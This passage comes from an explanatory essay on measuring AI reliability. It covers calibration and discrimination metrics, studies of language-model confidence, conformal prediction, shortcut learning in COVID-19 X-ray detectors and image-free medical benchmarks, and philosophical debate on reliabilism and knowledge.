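where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. The gaps in the table are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.1. The result can change if testers draw the bands differently.

Discrimination is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. It is usually called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The table has 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which make 84 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 59 pairs and ties in 16. Each tie counts as half a pair, so the AUROC is 67/84, or 0.80.

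The Princeton tests of agents reported one minus the Brier score. The score itself is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and for the table it is 0.175. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

Here p_k is a stated probability, n_k is the number of answers given with that probability, o_k is the share of those answers that are right, and a is overall accuracy. The first sum is the calibration error, which raises the score. The second is the resolution, which lowers the score when success rates differ between confidence levels. The last term, the base-rate uncertainty, depends only on accuracy and equals the score a system would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. For the table, the score is 0.015 − 0.050 + 0.210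 = 0.175.

A system can have perfect calibration and no resolution, like the assistant described earlier that gives every warning 70% confidence, so its user cannot tell which ones to check. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. One reports 80% confidence every time. The other reports 95% on 80 questions and gets 76 of them right, then reports 20% on the remaining 20 and gets four right.

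| | Always 80% | 95% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 20% | 5% |

The constant 80% is useless for sorting answers, but it can still help a user decide whether to use the model at all.

A model can also overestimate its chances overall but still tend to give higher probabilities to the problems it solves. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for up to three weeks. The researchers excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%,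 but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its probabilities still partly distinguished the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70.

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The published results for each confidence band imply a calibration error of about 0.27, a resolution of 0.01 and a base-rate uncertainty of 0.09. Almost all of the poor score therefore comes from the inflated confidence levels. Some of the inflation follows from the design, because problems whose difficulty the model underestimated were the most likely to get onto its list. The AUROC is also uncertain because it is based on only nine successes, some on closely related problems.

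Inflated confidence scores are fairly easy to correct if they rank answers soundly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, corrected the scores of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on the trivia test TriviaQA. They used 500 questions with known answers to fit a formula that converts the model's raw confidence into a more accurate probability. On new questions from the same test, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189. The AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the formula changes the scores without changing their order.

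To rank the answers better, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model to judge which ones were right, which raised the AUROC to 0.852. With thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the system released an average of 31% of its answers instead of 20%, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23% to 14.5%.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider ranking (discrimination) less useful in deployment than calibration. That is true for a user who has to take the stated number at face value. A company with a few hundred checked answers can repair calibration itself but cannot easily create discrimination, so discrimination is more valuable to it. The two researchers' main complaint is that developers publish neither. They found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini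 3.5 Flash, although most benchmarks already supply the right-or-wrong judgements needed for the measures.

### Getting a confidence out of a language model

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Testers need access to the token probabilities to do this, and many companies do not provide it. Longer answers also tend to score lower, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Testers can correct for length or ask the model a narrower question. For example, they can ask whether a proposed answer is true and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token.

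A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number is generated text and can depend on how the request is worded.

Testers can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Exact matching would treat "1912" and "It was in 1912" as different answers, so a method called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. If a share p_c of the answers falls into group c, the entropy is

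−Σ p_c log₂ p_c.

Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0. If seven mean 1912, two mean 1913 and one means 1910, the entropy is 1.16, and if all ten differ, it is 3.32. High entropy suggests that the model is making answers up, but low entropy is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it consistently.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement in 16 models on six tests, sampling each question 30 times. They also measured how much the answers changed when an irrelevant sentence was added before the question, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitor numbers. The table gives average AUROC values for three of the tests.

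| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement | Stability when context changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Stated confidence was no better than chance on two of the three. Agreement separated right from wrong answers much better on arithmetic and facts, but it was badly calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.39, because models often repeated the same wrong answer. The computation needed for thirty samples per question may be acceptable for a medical query but not for sorting a million emails.

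### Results for recent models

Wu and colleagues left most models that reason at length out of their main comparison because of the expense. Stated confidence looks considerably better in some of the leading models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times each on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts the model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

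The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, but they reached it in different ways. The fourth column below shows the score each model would have received if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence on every answer. The last column shows how much its actual stated confidence improved on that score.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if confidence were constant | Improvement |
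|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did well mostly because it was right more often, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence was about twice as informative about whether its answers were correct. The volunteer was less accurate than either model but the best at knowing which answers to doubt, though one person's results are weak evidence about people in general. Flash-Lite's users would have been better off ignoring its stated confidence and assuming that each answer had a 55% chance of being correct.

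*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests agents that search for answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more, its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of those answers were correct.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, shows how much these figures depend on the questions. It tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their average confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam, where they got 59% right, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern. A likely cause is that confidence changes too little with difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

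To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables give the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated an average chance of 34%, but the true figure was about 10%. Models marketed for reasoning were much better calibrated over the whole set, with an average ECE of 0.04 against 0.15 for the ordinary chat models, although their guesses were hardly more accurate.

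### Better calibration, worse results

In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each, without generating text. Its training rewards probabilities that match observed frequencies. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which stated its probabilities in text. The table gives the results for 1,373 medical examination questions.

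| | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| ECE | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| AUROC | 0.845 | 0.801 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.9 | 52.9% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 93.4% | 85.9% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.070 |

Jev had better calibration and discrimination, but GPT-6 Sol had the better risk-coverage curve. When a user accepted about half of the answers, roughly 94% of those accepted were right for either model. At higher coverage, GPT-6 Sol did better because it was more accurate overall, with 237 errors to Jev's 346. This supports those who put accuracy first, since users rely less on stated confidence to screen out errors when a model makes fewer of them.

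But a hospital would get the benefit only if it chose the threshold from that model's test results. If it instead accepted every answer with at least 90% confidence, it would accept 180 wrong answers from GPT-6 Sol and 48 from Jev. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences among 13 models of Jev's type, with error rates from 1.7% to 12.8% among answers given a confidence of at least 0.90. To compare two systems without relying on one fixed threshold, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the threshold until both answer the same share of questions and then compares their error rates.

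### Conformal prediction

Choosing a threshold from past results leaves open how well it will work on new cases. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about this. Instead of a single answer it produces a set of answers, and it promises that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate. For a multiple-choice question, a common version works like this:

1. Set aside n questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. Suppose n is 99.
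2. For each question, record a score of one minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the right option surprised the model.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate, α, and put the scores in ascending order. The cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With α at 10%, this is the 90th of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new question, include every option whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

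If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cutoff, and if it is, the set contains the right option. This holds however good or bad the model is. A poor model produces large sets, and a good one often produces a set with a single option, which a user might accept without review.

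The guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new type of patient or a new version of a form can break this condition.

Even when the condition holds, the method guarantees 90% coverage only on average. If 80% of patients have common conditions and the sets cover 95% of them, coverage of the remaining 20% could be as low as 70% and the overall rate would still be 90%. The guarantee also averages over possible choices of the 99 questions. With any particular 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Testers can apply the method separately to each group, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does, but they then have to choose the groups in advance and find enough checked examples in each. No method of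 this kind can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual patient without further assumptions or sets too large to be useful.

A related method limits how often a system releases a wrong answer across all questions. Terven and colleagues point out that this differs from limiting the error rate among released answers. A system can stay within a 5% limit and still be wrong in a quarter of the answers it releases if it answers only 20% of the questions.

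The correct answer also has to be among the options. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested models on 70 difficult cases with lists of possible diagnoses. In 18 cases the list lacked the correct diagnosis, so no set drawn from the lists could contain it in more than 74% of cases. For six of the nine model setups, a confidence threshold of 0.90 would have accepted at least one wrong diagnosis among those 18. When the researchers added "None of the above" to the lists, GPT-6 Sol never chose it.

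### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Distribution shift can worsen calibration even within one medical specialty. In the same rheumatology study, Jev answered about three-quarters of the questions from Spanish medical examinations with at least 0.90 confidence, and 98.5% of those answers were right. On the 52 difficult cases whose list included the right diagnosis, only 13 answers reached that threshold, and two of them were wrong. That sample is too small to give a precise error rate, but Jev was also overconfident on the cases overall. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points on the cases, while the two matched on the examinations.

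Terven and colleagues found a larger drop when they applied a selector trained on TriviaQA to another set of factual questions, NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, 84% of the released answers were right on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. At 0.85, the figures were 89% and 66%. The system would have scored better on NQ-Open by declining every question.

In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their true accuracy. In other subjects, it tracked only how consistently they gave the same answer. Confidence trained this way may therefore miss errors that a model makes consistently.

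Defenders of the accuracy-plus-confidence view can reply that users should recalibrate on their own cases and keep checking. This works well for a stable job with many similar requests. A hundred checked answers are enough to estimate a 90% success rate to within about six points, and if 300 checked answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. It works less well for unusual cases, because there are few past examples to check and the system may not detect that a case is unusual. A medical model that relies on an irrelevant feature of its images can also seem well calibrated until that feature changes.

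### Errors that do different amounts of harm

Confidence in an answer does not indicate how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a model gives a patient with a swollen joint a 62% chance of gout, 25% of a similar crystal disease, 10% of an infected joint and 3% of something else. The conformal set above, with its cutoff at 15%, would leave out the infection, the one that needs treatment within hours. If the joint were infected, the miss would count the same as any other towards the 10% allowance.

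The reply to this objection is that the user should work from the full list of probabilities, since the problem comes from reporting only the confidence in the top answer. If missing an infection does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, a 10% chance of infection is far more than enough to justify the test. This reply works when the possible outcomes are known and the model gives a sound probability for each.

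Rare disasters remain a problem, as they are for weighted accuracy, because their probabilities are too small for most tests to check. Confirming that an event happens no more than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 uses without it happening. Such rare events also have almost no effect on average calibration measures.

The choice of threshold can also lead a system to decline the wrong questions. Moros-Daval (2025) argues in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* that a rule for declining should consider how hard people find a question. A system can raise its accuracy by declining many easy questions, but its users would reasonably see that as a failure. The rule for setting the threshold can account for this by penalizing the system more for declining easy questions, provided that someone can rate difficulty.

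### Errors in the grading

A grader's mistakes can make a model look overconfident, as the faulty airline tasks did. If a model is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and the grader wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, the measured accuracy will be 85.5%.

Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses with suggestions from ChatGPT, and found that 40 responses their exact-match grader had marked wrong were right. The sample was not random, so it doesn't show how often the grader was wrong overall. The selector still beat the original filter on TriviaQA after the grades were corrected.

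*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that grading errors unrelated to a model's confidence make AUROC noisier and tend to pull it towards 0.5, but do not favour one confidence method over another. Errors that share a cause with the confidence are worse, because they can make a method look better than it is. For example, many graders that compare an answer's words with a reference mark long answers down, and multiplying token probabilities also gives long answers low confidence. With such graders, treating longer answers as less certain performed about as well as several proper confidence methods, but it came last when another language model did the grading.

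Model graders also agreed best with people in a review of 450 answers, so careful grading can remove much of the problem. The problem is harder to remove when a model grader and the system it grades have learned the same falsehood, because the grader will mark the confident error as correct and only an independent check against the facts will reveal it.

### Long texts and actions

A ten-page report is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so one approach is to split it into claims and ask for a confidence in each. If a report makes 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 36% if the errors are independent and 95% if they always occur together. A reader can't tell from the individual confidences how likely the whole report is to be right. Rating each claim also misses anything the report left out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept that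 confidence and correctness still lack settled definitions for long text, but see no reason to delay reporting calibration on tasks with short answers.

An agent's calibration can also depend on when it reports its confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tracks confidence at each step as agents answer questions that require several searches. One mid-sized open model was overconfident in the first quarter of its runs, underconfident in the middle and overconfident again in the last quarter, when a monitoring system would be most likely to intervene. Averaging over the whole run would hide much of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step. Newer agents were better calibrated in the Princeton tests, but good average calibration at the end of a task is of little use to someone who has to stop a bad step before it happens.

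A defender can suggest asking the agent, just before each step it cannot undo, for the probability that the step is correct. "Is this the correct refund?" has a yes-or-no answer, so a company can compare the stated probabilities with what its accountants later find. This would cover many routine actions, but it would miss steps that cause damage only in combination, and the company would have to know in advance which steps cannot be undone.

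The company also has to keep its records complete. If a person takes over every case below the threshold, nobody may learn whether the agent would have handled those cases correctly. Accepted cases may also go unchecked, because accepting them was meant to save time. To keep the threshold accurate, the company has to check a random sample from both sides of it, including answers the agent gave with near certainty.

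## Right answers for the wrong reasons in medical imaging

A system can be accurate and well calibrated on a test because it relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the test data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The system keeps giving right answers as long as that correlation holds, but users can't tell from its accuracy or stated confidence that the correlation may fail. Some of the best-documented examples come from medical imaging.

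### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated how the networks did it. They trained their own networks in the same way, on 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital and 408 images collected from scientific articles and websites. All 312 images labelled as COVID-19 cases came from the online collection, so anything that distinguished the two sources, such as a style of lettering, was almost as good a clue as the disease itself.

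A network that always answered "no COVID-19" would be right on 99.7% of these images. The researchers therefore reported AUROC, which measures how well a network distinguishes infected from uninfected patients. They also trained networks on a second collection, from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. They expected this collection to contain fewer shortcuts because all the images came from one region. The table gives DeGrave and colleagues' results, and its last column measures performance from a baseline of 0.5, the score for guessing.

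| Training images | AUROC on new images from the same collection | AUROC on the other collection | Loss of performance above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospital and online images | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

A news article from the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, overstates the first loss as a halving of accuracy. Only the part of the accuracy above chance fell by half.

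Other explanations did not account for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on the other collection. The online images might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, but when a Spanish X-ray was counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, the score on the other collection rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

The researchers then altered individual X-rays. Radiographers mark X-rays to show left or right, and the style of marker differed between sources. When the researchers gave one uninfected patient's X-ray the marker from an infected patient's image, the network's estimated chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Moving another uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the estimate from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. In each case, only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had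 a larger effect. These single examples show that the network could rely on such features, but not how often it did.

The networks had probably learned something about the disease too. When the researchers trained another network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, it made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed the markers and image borders. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such systems was probably rare or nonexistent, because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found no clinically viable imaging models. The episode is therefore better evidence about the testing of these systems than about harm to patients.

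### Medical questions with the image removed

Chatbots that accept images raise a similar problem. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. The researchers asked the questions with and without the images. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer from the text alone. Guessing would get 20% of those right. The table leaves out the weakest model.

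| Accuracy with image → without | JAMA | NEJM | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% → 83% | 81% → 68% | 66% → 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% → 75% | 80% → 65% | 67% → 37% |
| OpenAI o3 | 85% → 83% | 81% → 67% | 62% → 38% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80% → 78% | 76% → 66% | 59% → 34% |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 69% | 67% → 37% | 46% → 3% |

A doctor could answer many of the JAMA questions from the case description alone, so a high score without images isn't a fault in a model. But it makes the JAMA score a poor measure of how well a model reads images. The results on the 175 selected questions are more troubling. Without the images, GPT-5 kept 57% of its accuracy on them, or 38% of its accuracy above chance. GPT-4o scored only 3% because it mostly refused to answer, which was the best response to a missing image but gets the worst score when only accuracy is measured.

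To help locate the clues, the researchers replaced the wrong answer options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 38% to 20%, the rate expected from guessing, so the original wrong options had been helping it identify the right one. With images, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. This is evidence that GPT-5 was using the images, because a model that can read an image should easily rule out irrelevant diagnoses.

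The effect of shuffling the answer options is harder to interpret. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 5.7 points, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that models rely on the order of the options. With images, it rose by 4.6 points, which they attribute partly to chance. Out of 175 questions, these changes amount to only ten and eight questions, so chance could account for both. They also report that accuracy without images fell for all the models, but o4-mini's did not change.

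In the last of these tests, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Gu and colleagues conclude that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, although they accept that some new images may have been harder to read. The result also counts against the idea that GPT-5 ignored the images. If it had kept its original answers, at most 17% would have matched the new correct options, so it must have switched to the right option in at least 35% of cases.

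### Images that were never supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, extended this work to newer models. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, and sent them with no image attached. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind testers often use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing scans, it reported disease more often than a normal result or a missing image. Its most common answers included urgent conditions, such as skin cancer and a type of heart attack.

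If an image fails to upload in a hospital, a model that behaves this way may return a diagnosis instead of an error message. An accuracy test of any size will miss this problem if every image in the test uploads successfully.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard tests without the images and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. They did not correct this figure for guessing. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model gets 70% of such questions right with the images, random guessing would get about 50% right, which is 71% of the model's normal accuracy.

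Researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image-reading models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The new questions came from the same source as the training questions, so its accuracy is a sound estimate of how it would do on more questions of that kind. But it would be useless in a clinic, because it would give the same answer to a question whichever patient's X-ray came with it.

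As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images. On the remaining 240, GPT-5.1 scored 15%, down from 62% on the full set, and the two Gemini models scored 22% and 23%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a general medical test, the three models still scored between 39% and 52% after the same kind of deletion. Guessing would give 20% on either test.

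The deletion rule can remove many questions that really need an image. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so about half of these questions would be deleted by chance. The rule also keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer, which lowers the scores of any model that gives weight to the text. Asadi and colleagues say the resulting scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

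In a later study, *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models 839 questions from the Spanish examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The examinations were held in January 2026, so the models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. The best model answered 94.8% correctly. The odds of a right answer were about a third as high on questions with images as on text-only questions, and about a ninth as high when the researchers withheld the images. A model that gets 95% of the text-only questions right would therefore get about 86% of the image questions right with the images and 68% without them. The images helped, but the models could answer many of the image questions without them.

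None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, but on Google's exam of easy questions, those models still made most of their mistakes on images.

### Justified belief and knowledge

Suppose a COVID-19 detector relied on shoulder positions but was right 95% of the time wherever doctors used it. Philosophers disagree about whether a doctor should believe its results.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is likely to produce true beliefs. Under this theory, called process reliabilism, accuracy seems to be enough for justification. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, notes that if a doctor simply accepts a model's output, the probability that the resulting belief is true equals the model's accuracy over the relevant situations. The theory also doesn't require the doctor to understand how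 the model works, which may be impossible for a large neural network.

Vandenburgh accepts that such beliefs can be justified but argues that they may fall short of knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a justified, true belief about the time but does not know what time it is. In a legal example, if one company runs 80% of a city's buses, blaming it for every accident involving an unidentified bus would usually be correct but would not establish who caused any particular accident. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always says "no disease" is right 98% of the time without examining anyone.

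On a popular account that Vandenburgh adopts, these beliefs lack safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning it is also true in nearby situations in which the person would still hold it. Suppose the detector correctly reports COVID-19 because of a patient's marker. If an uninfected patient had received the same marker, the detector might have given the same report, and the doctor would have wrongly believed it. The doctor's true belief about the first patient is therefore unsafe.

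Accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how many individual diagnoses are safe. A model might diagnose 100 patients correctly and then be tested on ten altered versions of each X-ray, in which only the marker or the patient's position has changed. If it is right on 90% of the altered images, it may have failed on one version of every patient's X-ray, in which case none of the 100 diagnoses was safe against these changes. Or it may have failed on all ten versions for ten patients, in which case the other 90 diagnoses were safe.

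A reliabilist can ask why this matters if patients do equally well. Vandenburgh answers that people need knowledge before they stop investigating and act. That seems too demanding for medicine, since doctors often have to treat an illness they only suspect.

More practically, a doctor who doesn't know which features a model uses may make a worse diagnosis, even if the model is accurate. DeGrave gives the example of a system that recognises that a patient is elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. The inference is reasonable, but the doctor already knows the patient's age and may count it twice. Suppose the doctor has allowed for age and puts the odds of COVID-19 at 3 to 4. A positive result from the model multiplies the odds by 6, but a factor of 3 comes from age and only a factor of 2 from the lungs. The doctor should therefore multiply by only 2, which gives odds of 3 to 2, or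 a 60% chance of COVID-19. Multiplying by the full 6 gives odds of 9 to 2, or 82%.

### Choosing which cases to count

Accuracy and safety both depend on which cases are considered. A single chest X-ray can belong to many classes: all chest X-rays, those from one hospital, those of elderly patients, and those taken on a particular machine. A model's success rate may differ between these classes, and process reliabilism does not specify which rate determines whether a belief is justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Narrowing the class to a single X-ray does not help, because the success rate would then be either 0% or 100%.

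The results in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) illustrate the problem. The study trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospital systems, separately and together, and tested them at a third, in Indiana.

| Training hospitals | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.750 | 0.725 |
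| Second | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Pneumonia was much more common at one of the two training hospitals. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined images. Within either hospital, the same rule would score exactly 0.5 because it gives every patient there the same rank, so it could not help a doctor decide which patients in a ward to examine first. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931, but much of that may have come from recognising the hospital.

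The joint network's score also dropped the most between its training hospitals and Indiana, yet it was still the best of the three in Indiana. A large drop is a sign that the original score was inflated, but a hospital choosing between the networks should compare their performance on patients like its own.

Grote and colleagues summarise one answer to the generality problem, from the philosopher Stefan Buijsman. A process has to be reliable only in a limited range of circumstances similar to the actual ones, as long as the range is wide enough to rule out an accidental connection between input and output. This would exclude the stopped clock, which is wrong a minute later. But someone still has to decide which X-rays count as similar. Engineers make that decision openly when they write down the conditions and the mix of cases (the operational profile) that a reliability claim covers. The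 choice depends on what the claim is for, so a hospital manager and a doctor treating one patient may reasonably choose differently.

### Several signs of reliability

Juan Durán and colleagues developed a theory called computational reliabilism. As Grote and colleagues describe it, the theory bases trust in a model on four kinds of evidence rather than a single success rate. Developers should verify the model and validate it on tests, and show that it works in varied settings. The model should also have a record of successful use that meets the standards of the field, and the relevant experts should have reason to trust it. Gathering this evidence does not require understanding the model's internal workings.

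The theory accounts well for the COVID-19 networks. They passed the ordinary tests but failed in a new setting and had little or no record of use. Radiologists would also have objected to a diagnosis based on shoulder positions if they had known about it. A hospital that asked for all four kinds of evidence would have rejected the networks.

Grote and colleagues object that the last two kinds of evidence assume people in a field already agree on how to use such models and whose judgement to trust. They think machine learning often disrupts those agreements. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. Where practice isn't settled, the theory may take for granted the guidance that people wanted from it.

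This objection matters more in some fields than in others. Radiologists have long-established standards for reading chest X-rays and can judge a new pneumonia detector against them. In early 2020 no one had a long record of diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays, so experts' trust in a model could add little evidence beyond its test results. Even where such standards exist, a model's record does not show whether doctors make better decisions with its help. Grote and colleagues say that finding this out would ideally take randomised trials, which are harder to design for models than for drugs.

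A model may need moral justification as well as evidence that it is right. Smart and colleagues argued in 2020 that reliability alone cannot supply this justification. Vandenburgh cites them in support of the view that people affected by serious decisions can expect those decisions to rest on relevant features of their own case, and can expect someone to be accountable. For example, a hospital might allocate scarce intensive-care beds using a model that relies partly on which clinic took the X-ray. Even if the model's predictions were accurate because some clinics see sicker patients, a patient who was refused a bed could fairly object that the choice of clinic was no reason to refuse it.

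### Whether the test set was to blame

Someone who thinks reliability is accuracy on the right inputs can reply that accuracy is a sound measure and the original test sets were poor. The COVID-19 networks' flaw showed up in their accuracy scores, which fell as soon as the researchers tried the networks on X-rays from elsewhere. Removing the images from a medical benchmark also tests accuracy, under a different condition.

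Good evidence supports this reply. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each check for one kind of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative X-rays. The programs found both of these differences in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Good performance can also carry over to new hospitals. Rajpurkar (2021), in *CheXternal*, tested eight chest X-ray models on images from outside their training data without adjusting them. None was significantly worse than radiologists, and five were significantly better. All eight did worse on smartphone photographs of X-rays, but only three fell significantly below the radiologists.

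No one can sample every setting in which a hospital will use a model. A test at ten hospitals may include a million X-rays, but its sample size is only ten for judging how the model will do at an eleventh. If the ten were chosen at random and the model worked well at all of them, it could still fail at up to 26% of hospitals (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Future conditions are even harder to sample. A test in 2020 could not have included patients from later in the COVID-19 pandemic, and Grote and colleagues mention that many of the virus's early symptoms lost their value for prediction as it mutated.

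Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals, so testing there will not reveal them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, with an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher even on images from new sources. Suppose hospitals everywhere take X-rays from the front when patients are too ill to stand in the usual position. A detector that relied on the beam's direction would do well at every hospital that tested it, until they changed how they positioned patients.

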